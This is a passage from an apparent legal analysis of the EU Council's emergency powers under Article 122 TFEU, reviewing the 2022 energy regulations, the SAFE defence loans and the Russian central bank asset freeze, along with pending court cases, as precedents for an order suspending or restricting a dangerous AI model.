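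By 30 June 2024, states had collected €16.497 billion for 2022 and €9.653 billion for 2023, a total of €26.15 billion. The often-quoted figure of more than €28 billion is the total the Commission expected after all payments for 2023 had come in. Denys reports in *Energy price crisis* that this expected total, €28.661 billion, exceeded the Commission's original estimate of €25 billion, and that most states chose to spend the money on supporting energy consumers, especially vulnerable households.

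The regulation also provided for some actual assistance between states, which the case law on solidarity seems to require. A state whose net electricity imports were at least as large as its own production had to reach an agreement with its main supplier state on sharing the surplus revenues. Without an agreement, the exporting state would have collected all of these revenues, while customers in the importing state paid the high prices.

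### Joint purchasing and faster permits

The next two regulations restricted companies much less. Regulation 2022/2576 created a system in which European gas buyers could pool their demand and seek joint offers. Each state had to ensure that its gas companies pooled demand for at least 15% of the gas it needed to fill its storage. The companies did not have to buy anything in the end, but they had to notify the Commission before seeking very large purchases and could not use the system to buy Russian gas.

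The regulation also set default rules for sharing gas between states in a shortage. According to European Sources Online, the Council reached political agreement on the regulation on 24 November 2022, while governments were still divided over the gas price limit, and fully endorsed it only on 19 December. Leaving Parliament out saves time, but ministers still have to agree, and they may hold back one measure until they have settled another.

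According to the legal scholar Marin, Regulation 2022/2577 aimed to simplify the procedures for building renewable energy projects. It set deadlines for national authorities, such as three months for a decision on solar panels on buildings, and required them to presume that such projects served an overriding public interest. Companies benefited from these rules and bore almost none of the burden. For AI, the regulation mainly shows that the Council can use Article 122(1) to override ordinary administrative procedures, including some that protect other public interests.

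### The automatic gas price limit

*Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2578* (2022) is the closest of the five to an AI restriction, because it would have directly forbidden private parties to make deals that both sides wanted. It covered contracts for future gas deliveries, mainly those traded at the Title Transfer Facility (TTF), a Dutch hub whose prices serve as the European benchmark.

The Council of the EU wrote the trigger into the regulation itself, so that no institution had to vote when the moment came. Two conditions had to hold on the same three working days:

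- The TTF price for delivery in the following month was above €180 per MWh.
- It was also at least €35 higher than a reference price for liquefied natural gas (LNG) on world markets.

Once both conditions were met, exchanges could no longer accept orders priced more than €35 above the reference. For example, if LNG cost €160 and TTF gas stood at €210 for three days, the limit would take effect at €195. If LNG cost €190 instead, the limit would not apply, because the gap would be only €20. The second condition was meant to distinguish a European distortion from a worldwide shortage, in which a price limit would send the gas to buyers elsewhere. The Commission could suspend the limit if it endangered supplies or financial stability.

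Hungary voted against the regulation, and Austria and the Netherlands abstained, according to Agence Europe's *Gas price capping, EU Council endorses regulation on market correction mechanism* (2022). The regulation still bound all three. By February 2023, when the limit could first apply, prices had fallen far below €180, and the limit never took effect.

Ministers might hesitate to shut down a popular AI service, and an automatic trigger adopted in calmer times would spare them the decision. But the gas trigger used a price that was published every day, and that price was itself what the Council wanted to limit. The nearest equivalents for AI, such as losses from payment fraud or hours of power failure, are reported slowly and do not identify the model responsible. A score on a test of dangerous capabilities would point to a particular model, but it would depend on who ran the test and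 how hard they tried to bring out the capability. An automatic duty to report, followed by a quick vote, seems more realistic than automatic suspension.

The mandatory gas cut and the price limit, the two powers that look most like restrictions, were therefore never used. The revenue cap and the levy did cost companies money, and both were challenged in court.

### The levy before the Court of Justice

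A company can challenge an EU regulation in the EU courts only if the regulation affects it directly and either singles it out or needs no implementing measures. ExxonMobil's German and Dutch subsidiaries brought such a challenge against the levy in December 2022, but these conditions were hard to meet because the levy covered a whole sector and relied on national measures. The alternative was to sue in a national court and persuade it to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. An AI provider named in an EU order would be better placed, because it could challenge the order directly in the EU courts and ask them to suspend it until they ruled.

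The three cases that the Court of Justice heard on 9 June 2026 all came from national courts. In the account given by the Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearings* (2026), energy companies in Belgium, Ireland and Italy were contesting the national measures, and the Irish companies were contesting the regulation too. The courts' questions differed:

- The Belgian Constitutional Court (C-358/24, *Varo Energy Belgium*) asked whether Article 122(1) was a valid legal basis for the levy, and how far a state could change the group of companies that paid it.
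- The Irish High Court (C-533/24, *Vermilion Energy Ireland*) also asked about the legal basis, along with proportionality, retroactivity and the companies' rights.
- The Italian Constitutional Court (C-153/25, *Acea Produzione*) asked whether a state could extend the levy to companies that merely sold or distributed energy.

Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, one of the independent advisers who propose rulings to the Court, considers Article 122(1) a valid basis in his opinion of 22 October 2026 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). In his view, the levy was an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure that softened the effects of the crisis through a coordinated effort by the states. It did not harmonise taxes, so the Council did not need the unanimous vote that Article 115 TFEU requires for harmonising direct taxation. He also rejects the complaints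 about property and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because the levy was temporary and applied only to exceptional revenues. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

In answer to Italy's question, Rantos says that states may not in principle change the categories of companies that pay the EU levy. But they may use their own powers to tax other companies that made windfall profits, if the overall burden and objectives stay equivalent.

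Rantos's point about harmonisation is open to attack, because the regulation gave all states the same reference years, threshold and minimum rate, which looks rather like harmonisation. But each state calculated taxable profit under its own rules and could substitute its own measure, and the arrangement lasted two years at most. If the Court agrees with Rantos, the Council could use the ruling to argue that suspending one AI model for six months does not harmonise AI law, just as a one-off levy does not harmonise tax law, and so does not need Article 114. If the Court annuls the levy because the treaty has a separate article on taxation, the AI Act, which was adopted under Article 114, will become a much larger obstacle to restricting AI under Article 122.

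Scholars have been less comfortable with the levy than Rantos is. Most tax lawyers thought the treaty's specific articles on tax harmonisation took precedence over Article 122(1). Englisch rejects that hierarchy but still criticises how the Council conceived the levy, according to the article summary in Kluwer Tax Blog's *The contents of EC Tax Review, Volume 34, Issue 03, 2025* (2025). Lammers objects in *The EU Solidarity Contribution* that member states had themselves driven up gas prices by filling their storage far beyond what the EU's schedule required, which casts doubt on whether the levy was proportionate and whether the Council had met the conditions of Article 122(1). Lammers adds that the levy might breach the guarantees of fair treatment in international investment agreements. A foreign AI company with data centres in Europe could try a similar claim if such an agreement protected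 it.

The revenue cap has led to separate litigation over how states applied it. *Case C-467-24* (Rantos, 2026) concerns a Belgian law that capped revenues at €130 per MWh and started earlier than the EU cap. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether a state could go further than the regulation in these ways, and whether taking 100% of the surplus was compatible with the right to property. An EU order on AI that left room for stricter national versions would invite the same disputes.

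The Court's ruling on the levy will be immediately useful because the EU was considering windfall taxes again in September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU weighs windfall taxes on energy firms amid growing economic strain* (2026). A legal study covered in Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) suggests that the EU could avoid the unanimity rule by designing such a levy to pursue climate or energy policy goals rather than to raise revenue. The levy's content would still have to serve those goals.

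### Relieving scarcity and restricting supply

The energy regulations show that the Council can use Article 122(1) to cap what companies earn, tax their profits and limit the prices at which they trade, at least if the Court follows Advocate General Rantos. The Council took all these steps in response to a shortage or a price shock. AI models are in ample supply, and an AI restriction would deliberately withhold a model. Whether this difference matters legally depends on what one thinks made the 2022 measures "appropriate to the economic situation".

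The first reason to think that it matters is how the Council justified the regulations. The recitals of the windfall regulation describe the disruption as "a severe difficulty in the supply of gas and electricity energy products", which is almost exactly the example in Article 122(1), so the Council was not relying on the article's general words. The measures dealt with that difficulty in the market where it had arisen. Using less gas left more in storage, and the revenue cap moved money from producers who had gained from the shortage to customers who had suffered from it. According to the recitals, the cap was meant to imitate the revenues producers could have expected if supply had continued normally.

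By contrast, an AI restriction would interrupt a market that was working normally, at least in the sense that customers were getting what they paid for. The EU would be cutting companies off from a model they had built their products on, much like cutting off a factory's gas. The restriction would also take away a provider's ordinary income from the model, whereas Rantos defends the levy partly on the ground that it reached only exceptional revenues. On this view, the 2022 regulations are precedents for managing a shortage and don't justify creating one.

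The opposing case starts from the wording of Article 122(1), which gives supply difficulties only as an example and does not require every measure to increase the supply of something. Several of the 2022 measures would have restricted people who had done nothing wrong. Under a Union alert, a government could have told a factory to burn less gas than it was willing and able to pay for. The price limit would have stopped traders from agreeing on a price above it. The Council accepted these restrictions on individual companies because it thought the economy as a whole would suffer more without them.

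The same reasoning can apply to AI if one looks at the product that the model endangers. If criminals were using a model to shut down power companies or bank payment systems, the scarce goods would be electricity and payments, and the Council would restrict the model to keep them available. According to the recitals on electricity saving, cutting electricity use in one state also lowers prices in the others, because the markets are linked. Attackers can likewise use a model in one state to disrupt a bank in another, so a state that gives up the model would protect its neighbours as well as itself.

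The second argument is the better reading of the text, but the first is right that the evidence has a weakness. In the gas crisis, the restriction led almost directly to the benefit, because gas that a factory did not burn remained available to someone else. With AI, the Council would have to show that removing the model would reduce the attacks. The attackers might switch to a rival service or to weights they had already downloaded. If they could do so easily, removing the model would deprive honest users of it and do very little to protect the banks.

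A drafter relying on the 2022 precedents would therefore follow their methods closely. The gas regulation required states to consider sparing households and other protected customers, and the revenue cap left producers a return above what they had expected when they invested. An equivalent order on AI might block the model's ability to write attack code, or limit how many requests a new account could make, while hospitals and existing business customers kept access to the model's other functions. The energy regulations would be a much stronger precedent for such an order, which would resemble rationing more than a ban, than for withdrawing the whole model.

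## The defence loan scheme of 2025 and the exclusion of Parliament

In 2025 the Council used Article 122 to lend member states money for weapons. The European Parliament sued because it had been given no vote, and its case is the main one pending about the loans. The loans do not restrict any company, so we can learn little from them about what an AI restriction could contain. But they do raise the question of when the Council may use Article 122 even though the treaty offers an ordinary legal basis, which for AI is Article 114.

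### What SAFE does

The scheme is called Security Action for Europe (SAFE). *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) lets the Commission borrow up to €150 billion on the capital markets and lend it to member states to buy defence equipment, from ammunition to military AI. Member states have up to 45 years to repay. A government must normally buy jointly with at least one other country, and components from outside the EU and a few partner countries may make up no more than 35% of a product's component costs. The regulation also exempts the purchases from value added tax (VAT) and lets governments negotiate contracts without first publishing a notice.

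The Commission proposed SAFE on 19 March 2025, and the Council adopted it on 27 May, 69 days later. Nineteen states had applied for loans by the end of November, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reports that the Commission completed the first round in October 2026 by approving a loan to Hungary, leaving just over €21 billion for a second round. Almost €129 billion was therefore allocated before any court had ruled on the scheme.

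### Article 122 or Article 173

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Security Action for Europe* (2025) presents the worsening of Europe's security since the start of 2025 as a "sudden and exceptional event". Russia had moved to a war economy, and the United States wanted to reduce its role in defending Europe. The Commission expected this to disrupt the supply of defence products and strain public finances. It also feared that states buying separately would drive up prices and crowd out those with less to spend. It cited SURE, the pandemic loans for protecting jobs, as a precedent. Because of the urgency, it held no public consultation and carried out no impact assessment.

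Parliament brought Case C-560/25 on 20 August 2025. The Council's lawyers summarise its two pleas in a note, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (Council of the EU, 2025). First, Parliament argues that SAFE's aim and content make it industrial policy for the defence sector, which belongs under Article 173 TFEU. That article lets the EU help industry adjust to structural changes and encourage companies to cooperate, and it requires the ordinary legislative procedure. Second, Parliament argues that the Council breached its duty under Article 296 TFEU to explain its choice of legal basis adequately.

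SAFE's text supports Parliament's first plea. One permitted use of the loans is to "speed up the adjustment of the defence industry to structural changes", which is almost the wording of Article 173. The recitals also mention three related defence laws. Parliament and the Council had adopted two of them together in 2023, on ammunition production and on joint procurement, while the third, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), was still a proposal. Chieze (2026), in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, notes that the procurement law and EDIP both rely on Article 173, although the EDIP proposal contained special rules for a "security crisis". Those rules suggest that an ordinary law can include emergency powers.

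The Council justifies the regulation in its recitals by describing an exceptional situation beyond the states' control that threatens them with serious difficulties. This language comes from Article 122(2), the paragraph on financial assistance, yet the regulation cites Article 122 without naming a paragraph. The omission could matter because the "without prejudice to any other procedures" reservation appears only in paragraph 1. If the Court treats SAFE as financial assistance under paragraph 2, it could uphold the loans and say little about when the Council must use an ordinary legal basis instead of paragraph 1, the paragraph an AI restriction would need.

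The Commission has maintained its position. In May 2026, Defence Commissioner Andrius Kubilius called Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis", according to Bonini (2026), in *Kubilius*. "Sole" is a strong claim, but Parliament's alternative, Article 173, could not have supported the VAT exemption because it excludes tax provisions.

The two sides also disagree about whether anything sudden had happened. In Verfassungsblog's *Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (2025), Mattis Leson argues that an "exceptional occurrence" must come as something of a shock, whereas American governments had been signalling since the Obama years that Europe should do more for its own defence. Leson also finds little solidarity in the scheme, which does not distribute loans according to need. Its only fixed limit is that the three largest borrowers together may take no more than 60% of the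 total. Chieze considers the link between the war and the states' economic difficulties indirect but real, and expects the Court to intervene only if the Council made a manifest error.

Parliament probably has the stronger argument about aim and content, but that cannot decide the case alone. Almost every emergency measure also belongs to some ordinary policy field. Saving gas is energy policy, for example, and buying vaccines is health policy. If the existence of another legal basis ruled out Article 122, the Council could hardly ever use it. It is more useful to ask whether the ordinary route could have produced the measure in time. *Balkan* supports this approach. The Court accepted the emergency clause there because the existing common policy had "no adequate provision" for the urgent measures required.

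The Commission proposed the ammunition law on 3 May 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it 78 days later, on 20 July. SAFE took only nine days less. But EDIP had been under negotiation for almost 15 months since the Commission proposed it, and was still unfinished when the Council adopted SAFE. The Council could reasonably have feared a similar delay, though the recitals do not mention this. The second plea is more than a technicality because the recitals describe the danger at length without explaining why Parliament would have been too slow.

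The case was still pending in May 2026, and there appears to have been no Advocate General's opinion or judgment by early December. If Parliament won only on the second plea, the Council could use Article 122 in much the same way next time, with better recitals. A win on the first plea would be a far greater obstacle to an AI restriction under Article 122, especially if the Court held that the Council must prove the ordinary procedure unworkable.

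### Why Parliament wants the loans to continue

Parliament objects to its exclusion, not to the loans themselves. Its main political groups accepted Article 122 in early March 2025, according to the news site Eunews (2025), before the full Parliament warned about it later that month. In April its legal affairs committee decided unanimously that the legal basis was wrong, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. In June the committee recommended going to court by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Eunews.

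An EU act that the Court annuls is normally void from the start. For SAFE this would be chaotic, because by then the EU would have borrowed the money and governments would have signed contracts with arms manufacturers. However, the Court can keep some or all of an annulled act's effects in force, and Parliament asked it to do so. Kubilius said the aim was to keep the effects until Parliament and the Council adopt a replacement under the ordinary procedure.

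The request is sensible, but it means that a defeat would do the Council little harm, because it would still have had its scheme on time. Parliament would get its vote after governments had committed most of the money. Some MEPs seem to have been uneasy about both the legal risk and the precedent. In *Legal certainty of the Security Action for Europe instrument*, Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission how it would protect projects that SAFE was financing, and whether it meant to use Article 122 again for other parts of its rearmament plan. Fifteen of the 16 signatories belonged to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's centre-right group.

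Almost everyone involved in SAFE wants the loans to continue. By contrast, a provider whose AI model the EU had unlawfully suspended would want the order to end at once, and might claim compensation for lost revenue. The Court could still keep the suspension in force for a while if the model remained dangerous, but it would have to weigh that danger against the company's continuing losses.

### What Parliament loses, and the checks it has gained

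Article 122 does not require the Council to consult Parliament. The Council's president must inform Parliament after the Council grants financial assistance under paragraph 2, but the article requires no such notice for measures under paragraph 1.

Article 122 measures are formally non-legislative, as Mańko explains, so ministers also do not have to debate them in public, and national parliaments do not get the usual eight weeks to object that the EU should leave a matter to the states. If the Council outvotes a government, that country's citizens have no other representative who can vote on the measure. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned before SAFE's adoption that bypassing the normal process risked "undermining democratic legitimacy", according to the European Business Review.

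Parliament has been trying to limit its exclusion from Article 122 decisions since the pandemic. In a 2020 resolution on COVID-19, it called for less use of the article. That December, Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed a joint declaration under which Parliament can discuss, but not veto, Article 122 proposals that may have appreciable implications for the EU budget.

SAFE shows how little influence the hearing gives Parliament. Delegations met on 8 April and 21 May 2025, and Parliament's delegation pointed out that the EU budget would have to back the repayment of the loans for 35 years from 2036. The member states' ambassadors reached a provisional agreement on the text on the day of the second meeting, and the Council adopted it six days later. The declaration would probably not help Parliament at all with AI, because an order to suspend a model would cost the EU budget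 almost nothing.

A second check, which does not depend on money, is Rule 138 of Parliament's rules of procedure, in force since July 2024. Under this rule, Parliament invites the Commission to explain why it has chosen Article 122. The legal affairs committee can then examine the choice and start the process of challenging it in court. The rule would also apply to an AI proposal. But it cannot make the Commission change its proposal, and litigation is slow. The Court had still not ruled on SAFE more than 15 months after Parliament sued. At that pace, a six-month suspension of an AI model would expire long before a ruling, unless the Court agreed to hear the case faster.

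In November 2023 Parliament also proposed a package of treaty changes that would replace Article 122 with an emergency procedure in which Parliament and the Council decide together. Every member state would have to ratify such a change, and the governments would give up a power they now exercise alone.

### Does speed justify leaving Parliament out?

Defenders of Article 122 usually argue that it lets the EU react quickly. They can add that people may come to harm while Parliament negotiates, for example if criminals were using an AI model to empty bank accounts. They can also argue that ministers have democratic credentials of their own, since they answer to national parliaments.

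Yet Parliament can be quick. In March 2020 it and the Council took 17 days to pass a law that redirected EU investment funds to the pandemic. The fastest of the 2022 energy regulations, which were adopted without Parliament, took 16 days. The real advantage of Article 122 is more predictable speed, because one fewer institution has to agree. Parliament moves fast when most of its members want the measure, as they did in 2020. They might well be divided over shutting down a popular AI service, and lobbyists would have many more people to lobby. But only the expectation that Parliament would be late can justify bypassing it, not the expectation that it would disagree.

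### The ordinary route for AI

The Council would find this choice harder to defend for AI than for defence loans. Parliament and the Council have already adopted the AI Act together and amended it through the Digital Omnibus, so the Council would have difficulty arguing that EU policy made no provision for AI.

If an attack were already under way, the 250 days that the Digital Omnibus needed would help the Council to show that legislating through Parliament was too slow. But that figure alone would not be enough, because Parliament might offer to vote on a short amendment within two or three weeks. If the Council refused, a court might conclude that it had wanted to avoid Parliament rather than save time. A careful Commission would follow the sequence in *Balkan* and propose a brief suspension and an amending law on the same day. The suspension would end when the law took effect. Parliament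 would then control the long-term outcome, even if it had no say in the first weeks.

Leson's objection that nothing sudden had happened would also apply if the Council used Article 122(1) to pause an AI training run. Experts have been warning about dangerous AI models for years, and the legislature has had several chances to respond. When it wrote the AI Act, it deliberately left most research and development before a product's release outside its scope. The Council would be reversing a choice that Parliament had helped to make. It would need to point to something new, such as an incident during training that legislators had not foreseen, and not just a general worry about powerful models.

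A good reply is that an attack is just as urgent even if the EU should have prepared for it, and judges would be reluctant to leave banks or hospitals exposed because legislators had been slow. That reply is probably convincing for an order lasting a few weeks, but it becomes less so with each extension, since Parliament and the Council could use that time to legislate. They could also create a suspension power under Article 114 before any crisis, and the longer they wait, the more a foreseeable emergency will look like a failure to legislate.

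## The freeze on Russian central bank assets

The defence loans required nothing of private companies, but in December 2025 the Council used Article 122(1) to impose a prohibition. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) forbids financial institutions to return the reserves that Russia's central bank keeps in the EU, and it has no end date. Critics say that the freeze is a foreign policy sanction presented as an economic measure. An AI company could make a similar complaint if the Council banned its model for safety reasons but cited the expected economic damage.

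### What the regulation forbids

The regulation prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of assets or reserves belonging to the Central Bank of Russia, or to bodies that act for it, such as the Russian National Wealth Fund. *From Security to Economics* (Leichsenring and Popp, Verfassungsblog, 2025) puts the value of these assets at up to €210 billion. *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that most of them are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and investors.

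Institutions that hold the assets must keep the cash from maturing investments separate. They had to tell the Commission by 14 March 2026 what they held and what it was worth, and must update the information every three months. The regulation also protects them if Russia sues. Nobody in the EU may pay a claim that Russia or its central bank brings over a contract affected by the freeze, or enforce a judgment or arbitration award that either wins in connection with it. The regulation sets no fines of its own.

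The Council could copy much of this for AI. Although the freeze is aimed at Russia, the companies that must carry it out are in the EU, where authorities can enforce it. A restriction on a foreign AI model could likewise bind the cloud companies that host it in Europe, require them to report copies of the weights, and protect them if the model's provider sued for breach of contract.

### The veto that the regulation removed

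The EU had already frozen the reserves through sanctions, which fall under its common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Member states normally decide CFSP matters unanimously, so all 27 governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, and Hungary had threatened to refuse.

The threat became more serious once the EU wanted to use the assets to help Ukraine. Under the Commission's original plan, the EU would have borrowed the money from the institutions holding it and lent it to Ukraine, which would have had to repay only if Russia paid reparations. The plan failed, mainly because of concerns about liability and the guarantees member states would have had to give. The EU instead settled on a €90 billion loan backed by its own budget, with the frozen assets as security that a single veto could have released.

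Article 122(1) requires only a qualified majority, and the Council adopted the regulation on 12 December 2025 against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. The regulation leaves the sanctions unchanged, but the freeze no longer depends on their renewal, which any one government can block. The freeze now continues without a vote, and ending it early requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority.

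### The economic case for the freeze

The Council begins the recitals with the damage the war had already done. Annual growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points lower in the median member state than the Commission had forecast in autumn 2021. Between 2022 and 2024, governments spent more than €365 billion to soften the effects of high energy prices. Hosting people who had fled Ukraine may have cost them over €155 billion by 2025. Russia had also seized the assets of EU investors or forced them to sell.

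The Council expected Russia to spend any released reserves directly on the war, because its growth had slowed markedly and its public finances had deteriorated in 2025. The Council reasoned that a longer war would prolong economic uncertainty and require the EU to spend more on supporting Ukraine and its own economy. Russia could also use the money for more "hybrid" attacks, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights. The recitals name nine member states whose airspace had been violated in the preceding weeks.

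The Council's economic case for the freeze is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge, because member states were already suffering nearly all the kinds of economic harm it feared, and the Commission had figures for many of them. The freeze also fits the solidarity condition fairly well. Growth in the member states bordering the countries at war had been 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points below the EU average, so states far from the front were helping to protect those close to it. The regulation does not confiscate anything, and the Council relies on this when it calls the measure reversible and no stricter than necessary.

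However, the recitals do not mention the veto. Russia could not have recovered the money in December 2025 unless the EU let the sanctions lapse, so part of the emergency was that one of the Council's own members might vote against renewing them. Releasing €210 billion would do the same damage whatever caused the release, which supports the regulation, but this does not explain why the Council should treat a disagreement over foreign policy as an economic emergency.

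### Is the freeze a disguised sanction?

Leichsenring and Popp argue that the regulation violates the treaties. Their argument has four steps:

1. The main aim of the freeze is foreign policy, namely to act against Russia because of its war.
2. The treaties provide a special procedure for foreign policy measures, in which member states normally decide unanimously.
3. Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union forbids the EU to use its other powers in ways that encroach on that procedure.
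4. The Council therefore could not adopt the freeze by qualified majority under Article 122(1).

Most of the dispute is about the aim of the freeze. Leichsenring and Popp's best evidence is that the regulation's prohibition is almost identical to the one in the earlier sanctions decision. They ask why the same freeze should mainly punish Russia in one act and mainly protect the European economy in another. They add that the Commission's guidelines treat asset freezes as a typical sanction. The Commission also proposed the regulation as part of a plan to finance Ukraine, and based the rest of that plan on Article 212 TFEU, which concerns cooperation with non-EU countries.

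Both versions of this freeze are meant to keep money from a state at war, and the main change in December 2025 was the explanation for it. Two acts with the same wording can also have different aims. A limit on gas use, for example, might serve climate policy in one year and security of supply in another.

Leichsenring and Popp also call it an "open secret" that the Commission wanted to avoid the unanimity rule. This is probably weaker evidence, because since the titanium dioxide case the Court has judged a measure's legal basis by objective factors in its aim and content. A wish to avoid a veto should therefore not invalidate a measure that Article 122(1) properly covers.

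The step about Article 40 is less settled than it looks in the list. In a comment on the article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel points out that the Court has let the EU pursue foreign policy objectives under other legal bases, and calls the wording of Article 40 ambiguous. Leichsenring accepts that the Court has not yet ruled on how Article 40 relates to Article 122(1), and that economic measures may have foreign policy aims. The 2022 energy regulations, for example, also responded to Russia's war. But he replies that what matters is a measure's predominant purpose, and that an asset freeze can pass as economic policy "only with very creative reasoning".

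The critics seem to have the better argument about the main aim, but their case is not overwhelming. The Council can point to real losses, and courts usually give it latitude in complex economic assessments.

### A prohibition with no end date

The freeze ends when three conditions are met. Russia must stop its war of aggression, it must pay Ukraine enough in reparations that reconstruction has no adverse economic or financial consequences for the EU, and its actions must "objectively" have ceased to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU's economy. The Council must then amend the regulation, on a Commission proposal, to wind the measures down in an orderly way. The Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and then every 12 months, but the review leads only to a report, and the Council does not have to vote on whether to continue the freeze.

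The regulation describes these measures as temporary. JURIST's *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets* reports that the Bank of Russia considers the freeze indefinite because the money's release depends on the end of the war and on compensation. Leichsenring makes a similar point, noting that the Council's earlier Article 122(1) regulations on the war's effects all had time limits.

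There is a reasonable defence of ending the freeze when conditions are met rather than on a fixed date. Nobody knew in 2025 when the war would end, and with a fixed date Russia would have known how long it had to wait. The condition on reparations is harder to defend as a response to an emergency, because the freeze could continue after the fighting had stopped and the European economy had recovered if Russia had not paid. The Council would presumably answer that the EU would otherwise have to bear much of the cost of rebuilding Ukraine.

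The Council could also easily have adopted the freeze for one year and renewed it by qualified majority, as happens every six months under the medical supplies framework. Hungary could not have blocked the renewals, and ministers would have had to decide regularly whether the economic situation still justified them. The Council therefore did not need an open-ended prohibition to remove the veto, which weakens the argument that the regulation goes no further than necessary.

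### The cases before the EU courts

The Bank of Russia challenged the regulation in the General Court on 27 February 2026 (Case T-150/26). The bank relies on its right to property, access to justice and sovereign immunity, which protects states and their central banks from foreign courts (O'Kane, citing the bank's press release). It also says the Council adopted the regulation by majority vote, "bypassing the requirements of Article 215" TFEU (quoted in Interfax, 2026).

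Article 215 itself lets the Council adopt sanctions regulations by qualified majority, but only to carry out a foreign policy decision, which normally requires unanimity. That last plea can therefore succeed only if the freeze is really a sanction, which again raises Leichsenring and Popp's question about aim.

The complaint about access to justice concerns the ban on enforcing judgments. The regulation preserves the right to ask a court whether an institution lawfully refused to perform a contract. The EU courts can also still annul the regulation, because the Council cannot remove powers that the treaties give those courts. An AI company would probably reuse the pleas about access to justice and property, but sovereign immunity would not help it.

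The court has not yet ruled on the case. Most recently, in October 2026, it allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to intervene in support of the Council, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). The bank had objected that their applications were too brief, that they would add nothing to the Council's arguments and that so many parties would slow the case down. Belgium, where most of the money is, was not among the 12. In May the bank brought a second case, against the regulation that lets the EU use the frozen assets to repay its loan to Ukraine (Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* describes the claim).

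Hungary also sued (Council of the European Union, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026)). Leichsenring and Popp consider a challenge by an outvoted member state far more dangerous to the regulation than one by Russia. But Viktor Orbán's government, which had opposed the EU's use of the assets, has since left office. In November 2026 the court closed two related cases, about revenues from the frozen assets, at Hungary's request (РАПСИ, *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026)). Hungary's case against the freeze may therefore also end without a judgment, which would leave the bank to argue the point about unanimity.

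Hungary raised the same kind of objection in February 2026, when it asked the Court of Justice to annul a regulation phasing out Russian gas imports, partly because of the regulation's legal basis (MLex's *Hungary challenges EU law phasing out Russian gas imports*, 2026). Hungary's foreign minister at the time argued that the EU could ban energy imports only through sanctions, which require unanimity, and had wrongly treated the ban as a trade measure (IENE's *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice*). A judgment could show how the Court separates economic measures from foreign policy, though it would not interpret Article 122(1).

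### Would the same objection defeat an AI ban?

Suppose the Council banned AI models that can write working attack code, whoever had developed them, and justified the ban by the losses that cyberattacks would cause. A challenger could say that the real aim was security, and the Council would have to answer that, but most of the other arguments against the Russian freeze would not carry over. A ban that applied regardless of a model's country of origin would not look like foreign policy, so Article 40 would probably not apply. The obvious alternative legal basis, Article 114, also uses qualified majority voting in the Council, so using Article 122 would not deprive any government of a veto, though it would bypass Parliament, as the defence loans did.

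A ban on models from one country would be much more vulnerable to Leichsenring and Popp's argument. If the Council banned a Chinese model because it believed the Chinese government was using the model for sabotage, the ban would closely resemble a sanction. A member state that wanted good relations with China could repeat the argument almost unchanged.

A measure with a security aim can still have an economic legal basis. Leichsenring cites Case C-482/17 for the test of predominant purpose. In that 2019 case, the Court upheld stricter EU firearms rules under Article 114 over the Czech government's objection that they were really about crime and terrorism. But the precedent helps an AI law under Article 114 more than an order under Article 122(1), because Article 114 expressly requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health and safety protection, while Article 122(1) refers only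 to the economic situation.

The Council would therefore need its economic argument. Under the version it used for Russia, a security threat in effect counts as an economic one if it would do enough economic damage. Almost any serious attack would qualify, including the release of a deadly pathogen, because an epidemic would do enormous harm to the economy. The argument is so broad that there is good reason to expect the Court to limit it, perhaps by requiring that the measure respond to economic harm that has already begun.

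The Russian freeze could meet such a requirement, because by December 2025 the Council had nearly four years of losses to cite. A ban on an AI model that attackers were already using might well meet it too, but a ban based only on test results would not.

An open-ended order would also be harder to justify for AI than for the Russian assets. The Council calls the Russian freeze reversible because the central bank keeps its claim to the money. A suspended AI model loses value much faster, since competitors release better ones within months and customers move to them, so lifting the suspension after a year might give the provider very little back. A condition such as "until the model no longer endangers the economy" would leave the provider unsure how to meet it. The order would be easier to defend if it named the test the model had to pass and expired after a few months unless the Council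 renewed it.

### What a ruling would change

If the EU courts uphold the freeze, the Council will have a precedent for an outright prohibition under Article 122(1) based on indirect harm to the economy. It would be the most useful precedent so far for an AI restriction, especially if the judges also accept annual reviews instead of an end date. Companies challenging an AI restriction could still argue that, unlike the freeze, it was not based on documented losses.

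The effect of an annulment would depend on the court's reasoning. If the judges relied on Article 40, the ruling would mainly threaten bans on models from particular countries. If they held generally that expected economic damage cannot turn a security measure into economic policy, the Council would struggle to use Article 122(1) against an AI model unless the order directly protected some part of the economy, such as the payment system. If they objected only to the duration of the freeze, drafters of an AI measure could easily avoid the problem by adding an end date.

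The choice of legal basis also affects how closely a court can examine a measure. In September 2026 the General Court (2026) dismissed an earlier Hungarian case about revenues from the frozen assets, holding that it had no jurisdiction over decisions directly related to political or strategic choices in foreign policy. The treaties make an exception for sanctions against particular people and companies, so an AI provider named in a sanction could still sue. Under Article 122(1), however, the courts can review the whole measure, including the economic forecasts behind it. If the Council avoids the unanimity rule by treating an AI ban as economic policy, it must therefore be ready to prove its economic justification in court.

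## The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

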